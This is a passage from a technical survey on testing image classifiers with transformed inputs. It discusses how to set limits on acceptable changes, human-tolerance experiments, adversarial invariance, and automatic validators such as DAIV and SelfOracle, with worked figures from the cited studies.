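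The upper end slightly exceeds its limit, and the lower end doesn't quite reach its own. More repeats don't make this much worse, since the upper extreme never exceeds 1.35. For exact limits, the tester can take roots of the original end points instead of dividing the range. With two uses, each factor may then range from $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.837$ to $\sqrt{1.3} \approx 1.140$. Halving the end points themselves would be a serious mistake, because factors between 0.35 and 0.65 would remove much of the colour from every picture.

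Sharing a limit among repeats of a transformation can also fail when another transformation comes between them. For their main ImageNet tests, Sun and colleagues picked a sequence from the Pareto front that starts with brightness and contrast and later repeats brightness. Each brightness step can add at most 0.1, half the original limit of 0.2. If the contrast step multiplies every pixel by 1.3, the first 0.1 becomes 0.13, and the second brightness step brings the total to 0.23. The excess is small here, but a tester who relies on shared ranges should calculate the combined effect of the whole sequence or measure it on a plain grey picture.

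### A small change may still be an unfair one

Which changes count as smallest depends on the measure. Arif and colleagues calculated the Pareto front twice for the same network and photographs, once with structural similarity, which compares each changed picture with its original, and once with KID, which compares the changed pictures with the originals as whole collections. Both fronts had 27 members. With structural similarity, 21 members used one or two transformations and 4 used three. With KID, 11 used one or two and 14 used three. A tester who switched measures would therefore have inspected a rather different set of failures.

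A search that minimises a measure of change also tends to find changes whose size the measure underestimates. This may be one reason why scaling turns up so often in MetaVLM, since scaling's wide range makes it count as a small change. The effect can be worse in text. Deleting "not" from "the battery does not last" removes one short word, so the two sentences are close by most counts of edits or shared characters. A network that changes its answer from "complaint" to "praise" would be correct, but the search would place the pair at the most attractive end of the Pareto front because a tiny change had a large effect.

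Conversely, moving an underwater photograph sideways by 3% uses the whole permitted range and counts as 1.0, though few people would object if everything of interest stayed in view. So the front doesn't show how far along it a tester should go. It is more useful as a list for inspection, starting with the smallest change that made the network fail and stopping when someone who knows the task would no longer accept the picture.

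## Why no limit separates acceptable from unacceptable changes

No fixed number of degrees or pixels separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, because small changes add up to large ones, changes of equal size can mean very different things, and what is tolerable depends on what the network is for. If a tester could set such a limit in advance and treat every failure below it as fair, the person judging the failures would have far fewer pictures to look at. Some researchers argue that testers can still find a limit by measuring how much change people can cope with.

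### Small steps that add up

Rotating a handwritten 6 by one degree does not seem to change which digit it is, and neither does rotating it one degree more, but after 180 such rotations the picture shows a 9. If no one-degree rotation changed the correct label, the last picture would still be a 6, so at least one of them must change it, but nobody can say which. Around 90 degrees the shape lies on its side, and many people would hesitate to call it either digit. If a tester asked a hundred people to label the picture at every angle, the share answering "6" would presumably fall gradually over a range of angles rather than drop at a single one. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites paradox, after the heap of sand that loses one grain at a time.

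The same thing happens with pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 of its 784 pixels change. Anyone changing those pixels one at a time would struggle to say which change turned the 3 into a 5.

This argument defeats a limit that applies only to single steps, but it is weaker against a limit on the total change. If the total rotation is capped at 15 degrees, no 6 comes close to becoming a 9, however many steps the search takes. The cap is arbitrary, since a picture turned by 16 degrees is as fair a test as one turned by 15, but it can still be useful, just as an arbitrary speed limit is.

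### Equal distances, different meanings

Limiting the total change to an input requires a way to measure that change, and the usual measures don't reflect changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, producing a picture at an $L_2$ distance of 19 from the original. They then added random noise to the original until it reached the same distance, and the noise was invisible. A network should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but because both pictures are equally far from the original, any limit on this distance either allows both or excludes both.

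To see what this does to a test, let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label people would give to a picture, with $\bot$ for pictures that fit no label. For a seed input $x$ with label $y$, the smallest change that turns it into something else is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

If the tester sets the limit below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the search misses any failures among larger changes that leave the correct label the same. If the limit is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the search can reach pictures whose correct label has changed, and the test then counts the new, correct label as wrong and the old one as right. Raising the limit reduces missed failures but adds false ones. Because $\varepsilon^*$ differs from seed to seed, a single limit for a whole test set will usually produce some of both.

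Tramèr and colleagues showed that such pictures exist within limits that other researchers were using. Their program took a handwritten digit as the seed and searched for a similar image among training images of other digits, each slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized. It then moved the seed towards that image as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled a mixture of untouched and altered digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of those who saw the picture agreed on a new one. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the label changed for 21 of 100 pictures. With a limit of 0.4, it changed for 37. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit, and people gave 88% of these a new label when the limit was 0.4.

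They ran the pictures through a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The network agreed with people on 60% of the program's pictures (a later passage of the paper gives 63%) but on only 12% of the hand-made ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

Those percentages mostly measure how well the program and the researcher could redraw a digit within the limit, so it would be a mistake to read them as failure rates. The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's pictures, so it disagreed with people roughly as often as the program changed their minds. Likewise, the 12% is what remains after the 88% that the researcher had turned into other digits. But the percentages do prove that the guarantee, whose mathematics is sound, covers many pictures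 for which the guaranteed answer is wrong.

Training a network to withstand larger changes made this worse. On the program's pictures at the 0.4 limit that had been relabelled by people, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a network that scores 60% on the standard robustness test at that limit, matched them only 8% of the time. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, describes the extreme case of a network that gives the same answer to every input. Such a network is useless, but it satisfies the metamorphic relation perfectly because no transformation can change its answer.

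Digits are easy to redraw this way because they are nearly black and white and 0.4 is a large change. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no one had trained networks that withstand changes of that size on any other kind of image. For photographs, they rely on other researchers' work, in which a change of 16/255 per pixel, about 6% of the scale, was enough to make a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

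Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance between pictures is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with people's judgement if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could keep one example of each digit and give a new picture the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect classifier could create such a distance by setting it to 0 for two pictures of the same class and 1 otherwise.

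The proof rules out a measure that is right everywhere, but a tester can manage with much less. It is enough if the label stays correct within the limit for nearly all seeds, and a tight limit on an ordinary distance can achieve this. The measures people use are some way from being right everywhere. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compares several of them with human eyesight on changes such as rotation, scaling and shifts in colour, and finds none that behaves like a person, even by its most lenient test.

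### The same blur in a car and in a photo album

Suppose, for illustration, that a network fails under a particular blur that affects one picture in 10,000. The blur probably won't occur in an album of 2,000 photographs, and if it does, a picture ends up in the wrong folder. A car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 10,000 in less than six minutes. Real blur also tends to last for many frames, so the car might have a full second of it every three hours or so, which is harder to handle than a single bad frame. The frequency is irrelevant if an attacker can smear the lens, and in security testing generally.

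The choice of transformations also depends on the use. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses three of fifteen common corruptions. It includes JPEG compression because such models will inevitably be given compressed pictures, and leaves out motion blur because blur may change what a picture means. Leaving out motion blur would be strange in a test of a car's vision model, since the car's camera is moving most of the time.

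Aviation safety engineers sometimes derive an exact limit on failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives one for a component that detects a certain kind of sign while an aircraft taxis. The average probability of missing the sign must stay below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000. This requirement applies to the component's final output, which combines several detections, and not to single pictures. For example, if the component had to detect the sign in at least 6 of 10 frames, it could miss the sign in four frames without failing, but a fifth miss would be a failure. The requirement therefore limits how often the system may fail, but does not set how far a test picture may depart from its original.

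No single limit can serve every application, because which changes are acceptable depends on how the network is used. The people responsible for one application might still find a good limit for it.

### Measuring what people tolerate

If the label depends on what people see, an experiment should be able to show how much change stops them from recognising the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that a network should withstand any change that doesn't affect human perception. They separated changes that nobody can see from visible changes that leave objects recognisable. In their example, noise too faint to see made a well-known object detector mistake a sign for a traffic light.

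Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the proposal into a measurement. They first needed a scale that was the same for every transformation, because one setting can have opposite effects on two pictures. Brightening helps in a dark photograph and hides objects in a bright one. Their scale, called visual change, uses a measure of picture quality known as VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

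$$\Delta_v(x, x') = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')$$

Visual change is 0 for an untouched picture and 1 for a picture with nothing left of the original. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, also count as 0.

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment with eight transformations. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 altered pictures covering as much of the scale as possible, and five people judged each altered picture and each original. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

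To find the tolerated range for frost, for example, they sorted the frosted pictures by visual change, divided the scale into intervals and smoothed the results. In each interval, a statistical test compared people's accuracy with their accuracy on the originals. The tolerated range ends where accuracy drops significantly. A second range, calculated in the same way, ends where people's answers stop matching the answers given for the originals. The network has to meet one requirement for each range:

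- Within the first range, its accuracy on altered pictures must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Within the second, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under the very slightest changes. This requirement needs no correct labels.

The table gives the ends of both ranges for photographs from ImageNet.

| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to | Same answer holds up to |
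|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

By this measure, frost can remove up to 91% of a picture's visual information before people's answers begin to change. (For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86, which differ from the values in its table.) People tolerate much larger changes than the barely visible ones in most research on attacks, which is a good reason to test networks on these larger changes too. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, the networks lost between about 1 and 10 percentage points. On ImageNet, most losses were half a point or less.

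However, the test is stricter for networks than for people. People's tolerance ends only when the data show that they have got worse, whereas a network passes only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that it hasn't. A network with the same accuracy on altered and original pictures would pass about one time in twenty. The losses on CIFAR-10 are too large for this to matter much, but some of the failures on ImageNet may be due more to the strictness of the test than to any weakness in the network.

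### What the measured range leaves open

The end of the range depends partly on how many people take part. If people are right about 95% of the originals, a drop to about 92.7% is significant with 250 answers per interval, but a drop to 94.3% is enough with 2,500. A larger experiment would therefore give a narrower range even if people's eyesight were the same. A tester who wants a stable limit would do better to decide how large a drop matters and measure where it occurs. The size of that drop is still an arbitrary choice, which the experiment was supposed to remove, but a choice about people's accuracy is easier to discuss than one about pixels.

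Hu and colleagues measured each transformation separately, so their results give no limit for a sequence of transformations. Visual change can be calculated for a picture that is both blurred and discoloured, but people tolerated a change of up to 0.98 for blur and only 0.48 for colour jitter. If the combined picture scores 0.7, the results don't show which limit applies. VIF also can't handle geometric changes, so the method can't be used to judge the rotated 6.

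The ranges apply to one task and one kind of picture. Recognising a car is easy, and a blur that leaves a car recognisable can make the number on a speed-limit sign unreadable. Even for the same question about cars, the limit for frost was 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues state that the data are specific to the task, the kind of image and the transformation. They found that random subsets of their ImageNet pictures gave much the same results as the full set, but close agreement was likely because the full set contained the subsets. An undated web page, *Human Experiment*, describes similar experiments for locating and outlining objects.

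People also differ, and the experiment pooled everyone's answers, so it can't show whether a few participants failed at 0.6 while others still succeeded at 0.95. Someone who is colour-blind may react differently to colour jitter. Viewing time matters too, since a driver who watches an approaching sign for three seconds can make out more than someone who glimpses it for 200 milliseconds. And because the range describes an average, some frosted pictures within it may be unreadable. A tester can use the range to show that a network does worse than people overall, but to judge a single failure, the tester still has to check whether people can read that picture.

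A follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, drops the single cut-off and plots accuracy against visual change for people and for 21 networks. It uses answers from 7,718 people on 14 transformations, this time with 16 categories to choose from. Human accuracy declined slowly at first and then faster beyond a turning point, which depended on the transformation. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once visual change exceeded 0.85.

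Shen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the work such experiments take. Four kinds of noise had nearly the same effect on people, as did five kinds of blur, so results for one member of a group can stand in for the others. This helps with single transformations, but there are far too many possible sequences to measure them all with people, and the new experiment is still limited to changes of pixel values.

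### Four positions on what is acceptable

Many researchers and testers settle for a fixed distance or a fixed severity level. Such a limit takes very little work to check, anyone can reproduce it, and mathematical guarantees like the digit reader's depend on having one. It works well for comparing networks, or two versions of one network, because using the same limit for both matters more there than putting it in the right place. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose it. ImageNet-C, a standard collection, applies 19 corruptions to photographs at five severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats common corruptions like these as safe because they preserve the true label, but they can't preserve it in level 5 pictures where the object has disappeared.

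The case for limiting changes to the range that people tolerate is strongest when the network takes over a task that people do well at a glance, such as spotting pedestrians. This limit does not help with a malware detector, because people cannot tell whether a file is malicious by looking at it. It also does not settle what to expect from machines that do better than people. For example, if a manufacturer sells a camera system for its night vision, the fact that a person would have seen nothing either is a poor excuse for its failures.

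Tian and colleagues tested their steering networks with changes that were plausible in the conditions of use, a standard that can justify severe changes that a distance limit would forbid. Hu and colleagues note that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics, and Shen and colleagues suggest giving it extra weight for networks used in the Arctic. However, it is hard to find out how often some conditions occur. A weather service can supply the number of foggy days, but probably not how often fog coincides with a loose camera bracket and a dirty lens. Plausible pictures can also be unfair tests of a classifier. Fog thick enough to hide a sign completely is realistic, and a car should then slow down, but no answer from the classifier about the sign would be correct.

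Equivalence by construction is the only one of the four with a sharp line. Two programs either behave identically on every input or they don't, and a series of behaviour-preserving edits still preserves behaviour, so the problem of the rotated 6 doesn't arise. For a network that looks for bugs in code, this is a better test than any distance measure. But it works only if the correct label depends on behaviour alone. Wrapping a line in `if(true)` leaves the behaviour unchanged but makes the program harder to read, so a network that rates readability should change its answer. The edits must also actually preserve behaviour, and many of the published code transformations mentioned earlier did not. Photographs have almost no comparable test, because no definition of a stop sign is exact enough to prove that a darkened one is still a stop sign.

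These positions can be combined. A team testing a car could choose plausible transformations, use data from people to remove the unreadable extremes, and state the remaining limits as distances so that others can repeat the test.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical limit on the changes a system must withstand or on how often it may fail. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

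### One network, three failure rates

The table shows invented results for two networks that classify road signs. Each row covers 200 altered pictures. The last two columns give the failure rate a tester would report for all pictures up to the upper end of that row, if the cut-off were set there.

| Visual change | People wrong (%) | Network A wrong (%) | Network B wrong (%) | A with cut-off here (%) | B with cut-off here (%) |
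|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 9 | 28 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 65 | 45 | 21 | 14.6 |

Testers can correctly report different failure rates for network A, depending on the cut-off they choose. A tester who stops at 0.4 reports that it fails on 2% of pictures, one who stops at 0.6 reports 4%, and one who follows people's tolerance up to 0.8 reports 10%. The cut-off also affects which network looks better, since A looks better than B at 0.4 and 0.6 but worse at 0.8.

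The reported rate also depends on how many pictures fall into each row. If the tester had generated 600 pictures between 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 200, A's rate up to 0.8 would have been 16% rather than 10%, with no change in the network. The rates for the separate rows would have stayed the same.

For these reasons it is better to report the whole curve of failure rate against size of change, with people's error rate beside it where available. Readers who care about mild disturbances can look at the left end, and those who expect heavy fog can look further right. Unlike any of the single figures, the curve in this example also shows that A gets much worse between 0.6 and 0.8, where people still read nine signs out of ten, so a developer would want to start with that range.

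Shen and colleagues found real cases of both problems. Two versions of one network had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's pictures with Gaussian noise, but one did better over the full range of visual change. ImageNet-C contained almost no noisy pictures with a visual change below 0.5, so accuracy on it didn't reflect the difference. With another kind of noise, one network stayed closer to human accuracy than another up to a visual change of about 0.8, but fell well behind the other network at larger changes.

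The results of a guided search need a different curve, because the share of its candidates that fail is not a failure rate. The tester can instead record the smallest change found to make the network fail on each seed input, then plot the share of seeds with a failure at or below each size. If 3 of 100 seeds fail within a size of 0.4 and 20 within 0.8, the curve rises from 3% at 0.4 to 20% at 0.8. The report should state the search budget, because a longer search may find smaller changes or more failures and so can only raise the curve.

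A curve's horizontal axis is still a measure of distance, with all the faults of such measures, and whoever approves the network for use still has to decide which part of the curve matters. But that person usually knows more about the use than the tester does, and can change that decision later without rerunning the test.

### Clear cases on both sides

A 6 rotated by two degrees is still a 6, and a completely black image shows nothing. Experts can't agree on the angle at which a rotated 6 stops being a 6, but their disagreement is no reason to doubt either of these judgments.

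*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The experiment covered 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at one strength. In 7 of them, people did not do significantly worse than on undistorted pictures. In 11, their accuracy could not be distinguished from chance. The other 47 fell in between. Xu and colleagues rescaled the results by how far people's accuracy had fallen, and a statistical model divided the conditions into four groups, from nearly normal to extreme. The extreme group consisted of exactly the 11 chance-level conditions.

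That leaves 47 conditions in the middle, so the blurred region is wide, at least for distortions that the original experimenters chose to make people fail. The boundaries between the groups are also rough, because each condition had only four participants. But many of the middle conditions are still usable tests. If accuracy falls from 98% to 85%, for example, the task is measurably harder for people, though they still name the object correctly most of the time.

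A tester can sort failures without deciding exactly where acceptable changes end. If nearly everyone can still label the changed picture correctly, the failure counts against the network. If nobody can label it, the picture is no use for measuring the network's accuracy, and the tester can discard it. This leaves fewer pictures to examine more closely and show to people.

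## Checking the found inputs with automatic filters

A search can return thousands of failures overnight, far more than a team can review, so testers first use software to discard those where the picture is invalid or its seed's label is no longer correct. Most filters don't check for either problem directly. They measure how closely the picture resembles its seed or the network's training data, and reject it if the resemblance is too weak.

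### Similarity scores

The simplest filters compare the changed picture with its seed. DeepEvolution did this with structural similarity, or SSIM, which slides a small window over both pictures and compares what it finds at the same position. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for one window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

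where $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the pixel values, and $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance. The first factor compares brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern together. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

Suppose a tester rejects every picture with an SSIM below 0.95. Darkening a picture by 0.2 leaves the second factor at 1, but in a window with an average brightness of 0.5 the first factor drops to $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.88$. If most windows are like this one, the filter rejects a picture that anyone can read. Now suppose a search redraws the 3 on a speed-limit sign as an 8, and the digit covers 5% of the picture. If the windows there score 0.2 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.96, and the filter accepts a picture whose correct label has changed.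 SSIM also gives low scores to geometric changes because it compares fixed positions. For example, black and white stripes one pixel wide score close to −1 when shifted by one pixel.

Multi-scale SSIM reduces some of these problems by shrinking both pictures several times and combining the comparisons at each size. Another common score, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), feeds both pictures to a network trained to recognise objects and measures how differently its neurons respond. It weights the neurons to match people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Mzoughi and colleagues used it when they compared test generators. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than SSIM does, but it still measures distance from the seed, and a short distance doesn't guarantee that the seed's label still applies.

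Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, filtered pictures by similarity scores and then asked people to judge those that passed. A generative network trained on real pictures drew new ones, and a program altered each drawing until a classifier changed its answer. To pass the filter, the altered picture needed an SSIM of at least 0.95 with the original drawing and had to stay within a limit on pixel distance. The limits were the same for all three image collections. People judged 25 pictures for each of seven generator settings. Over all seven, they accepted 60% of the handwritten digits, 96% of the pictures of clothes and 59% of the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

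A strict similarity filter thus let through many pictures that people rejected, probably in part because the starting picture was itself a drawing. Merabishvili and colleagues show one starting digit that the classifier accepted but people did not, and a picture that closely resembles an unreadable drawing is unreadable too. Starting from real photographs avoids that problem, but not the problem of the redrawn 8.

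### Validators that rebuild the picture

Other filters work without the seed. They use a variational autoencoder, which is two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder redraws the picture from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the redrawn picture. It also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that neighbouring codes produce similar pictures.

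Because the code has limited room, the autoencoder learns what its training pictures have in common and reconstructs pictures that lack it poorly. If it has seen only white digits on black backgrounds, it will tend to redraw a 5 on dark grey as a 5 on black. If every background pixel is off by 0.2, the average squared error there is 0.04, perhaps several times the error on an ordinary digit. A validator measures this error and rejects the picture if the error is above a threshold.

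DAIV and SelfOracle, the two best-known validators of this kind, differ mainly in how they set the threshold. DAIV, which Dola and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs a collection of outsiders, pictures that certainly don't belong to the domain. For a digit reader these might be pictures of clothes. Its decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, and DAIV combines the error and the spread into a fidelity score, which is high for familiar pictures. The program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the training data from the outsiders, as measured by

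$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of insiders accepted, $FP$ the number of outsiders accepted and $FN$ the number of insiders rejected. With 100 pictures of each kind, a threshold that accepts 95 insiders and 10 outsiders gives $F = 190/205 = 0.93$. A stricter one that accepts 85 and 2 gives $170/187 = 0.91$, so DAIV would use the first. The result depends on the outsiders. If they are easy to tell apart from the training data, the threshold can end up in a place that is useless for borderline cases.

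SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues designed in 2020 to detect unfamiliar conditions in self-driving cars, sets its threshold from the training pictures alone. It fits a Gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, to the errors on those pictures. The tester then chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary pictures that the validator may wrongly reject, and the curve gives the matching threshold. If the errors average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, a rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 25, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at about 40. Lowering the rate therefore lets in more strange pictures, such as one with an error of 30, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many of them are unreadable.

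### Validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella also used their 220 raters' answers to test both validators. They ran five test generators on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified pictures for each of the two digit collections, all from seeds showing a 5. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet pictures each, from seeds showing a pizza. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal codes of a generative network, and DeepJanus redraws a digit by moving the control points of its outline. None of them searches for sequences of transformations, such as a rotation followed by a blur, so the percentages don't apply directly to those searches.

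They trained the validators on the same data as the classifiers and set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%. Two raters chose a class for each picture or said that none applied. Riccio and Tonella left out pictures that only one rater called valid, so the human columns below cover only the rest. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Pictures | Generator | DAIV accepts (%) | SelfOracle accepts (%) | People accept (%) | Label kept, if people accept (%) | True misclassifications (%) |
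|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 | 74 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Digits | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 | 53 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 | 60 |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 | 48 |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
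| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 | 37 |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 5 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 | 50 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(For DLFuzz's digits, the paper gives SelfOracle 85% in one table but counts every picture as accepted in another.)

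Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, and call this a good match. That is too generous. The raters agreed with each other on 914 pictures and accepted 819 of them, so a "validator" that accepted everything would have matched them 90% of the time. DAIV matched them on 70% of the 914 pictures and SelfOracle on 81%. (The 78% is an average over the three collections, which gives the few ImageNet pictures extra weight.)

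The filters did worse at their main job, catching bad pictures. People rejected 95 pictures, of which DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. But 30 of DAIV's catches and all 29 of SelfOracle's were house numbers from DeepJanus, and the filters rejected nearly all of those house numbers, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 bad pictures, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle none.

The validators disagreed with people on most of DeepXplore's digits. Both accepted all 18 pictures that people had rejected. Of the 75 that people could read, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. DeepXplore often leaves the background slightly grey, which people ignore but an autoencoder trained on pure black backgrounds can't reproduce. It also turns some digits almost completely black or white, and a network trained on thousands of black backgrounds can probably reproduce a nearly black picture easily.

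ImageNet caused the opposite problem. Its photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learned to rebuild nearly any arrangement of edges and textures, and both validators accepted all 80 generated pictures. Some of Sinvad's were patchworks of realistic fragments that didn't form an object. DAIV's outsiders, photographs of celebrities' faces, didn't help because the autoencoder could rebuild many of those too. The validators accepted 100% of Sinvad's pictures and the raters 60%, but the raters' figure is based on only the 10 of 20 pictures they agreed on, of which they rejected 4.

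### Eight true failures in a hundred

Neither validator checks the label, and for some generators that matters more than validity. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The share of reported failures that were true misclassifications is therefore

$$0.90 \times 0.09 = 0.081$$

or about 8 in 100. Both validators had accepted every one of these pictures. In the other 92 cases the picture was unreadable or showed a different digit, and for many of those the classifier's "wrong" answer may have been right.

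The 8% is uncertain because it leaves out 26 of the 100 pictures, on which the raters disagreed. Six of the other 74 were true misclassifications. The share of all 100 would be 32% if every disputed picture were also a true misclassification, and 6% if none were. Pictures that two raters disagree about are unlikely to be good tests, so the true value is probably near the lower end of that range.

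Raters may also have misread some house numbers regardless of how they were altered. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, which is unlikely to turn a 5 into another digit half the time, yet raters read half of its valid house numbers as something other than a 5. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide and often include neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the untouched originals too. Riccio and Tonella don't report how people did on the originals. But raters' mistakes alone can't easily explain the large gap between DLFuzz's 50% and Sinvad's 9%.

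### Rejecting the tests that matter most

The grey backgrounds illustrate a problem that better autoencoders won't remove. A tester wants to know how the network handles fair inputs that its training data didn't prepare it for. The validator learns what is valid from that same data, so it treats unfamiliar inputs as invalid. If the data contains no foggy stop signs, the autoencoder will rebuild a lightly fogged sign badly and reject it, even though drivers can read it. The remaining failures will come mostly from familiar conditions, and the tester may conclude that fog isn't a problem.

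A validator of this kind also can't usefully check a generator trained on the same data. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations produce pictures by sampling from what they learned about the training set, and the validators accepted at least 90% of these pictures on every dataset. The high acceptance rate confirms only that the generator and the validator learned similar things from the same data.

Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on pictures with faint noise added and including information from people about what pictures mean. A tester could go further and train the autoencoder on pictures with all the permitted tilts, shadows and fog. It would then accept the lightly fogged sign, but it would also accept whatever else the tester had put in, so the filter would mostly enforce limits the tester had already chosen by hand.

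Rejecting unfamiliar inputs makes sense if the finished system will do the same. For example, a car might use SelfOracle to hand control back to the driver when the camera image looks unfamiliar. If the driver has time to react, a failure on an image that SelfOracle would flag is less serious, and the tester can reasonably set it aside. The monitor then needs its own tests, including a count of how often it interrupts the driver unnecessarily.

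For any other use, it is safer to have people check a sample of the rejected pictures as well as the accepted ones. Suppose a filter accepts 700 of 1,000 failures and rejects 300, and people check 50 from each group, finding 45 fair tests among the accepted pictures and 20 among the rejected. That suggests there are $0.9 \times 700 = 630$ fair tests among all the accepted pictures and $0.4 \times 300 = 120$ among all the rejected ones, so the filter is discarding about 16% of the fair tests. If most of those 120 show fog, the tester also knows what the filter is getting wrong. A sample of 50 from DeepXplore's rejected digits would have revealed the problem, since people could read every rejected digit on which they agreed.

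### Searching inside a generative model

Some researchers try to avoid filtering by searching only among realistic pictures. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, search the latent codes of a variational autoencoder instead of the pixels. Their program changes one number in the code at a time by a random amount, decodes the result into a picture, and keeps the change if the objective improves. In their comparison, a search over pixels produced something like static, while the search over codes reached the same objective value with a picture that looked like a digit. Kang and colleagues note that the autoencoder was trained on only a sample of realistic pictures and may represent the rest badly.

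Kang and colleagues later supported the claim of realism with a study, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024), in which more than 500 people made 18,000 judgements about 800 pictures. The pictures were meant to confuse a classifier between two classes, and the raters said whether each one looked like both. People found Sinvad's pictures more confusing than those from other methods and took longer to judge them. The study concludes that the search stays close to the space of realistic pictures, and that may be right. But a picture that looks equally like a 4 and a 9 has no single correct label, so it can't show that the classifier was wrong. The finding fits Sinvad's results on house numbers, where most pictures were valid but few kept their label.

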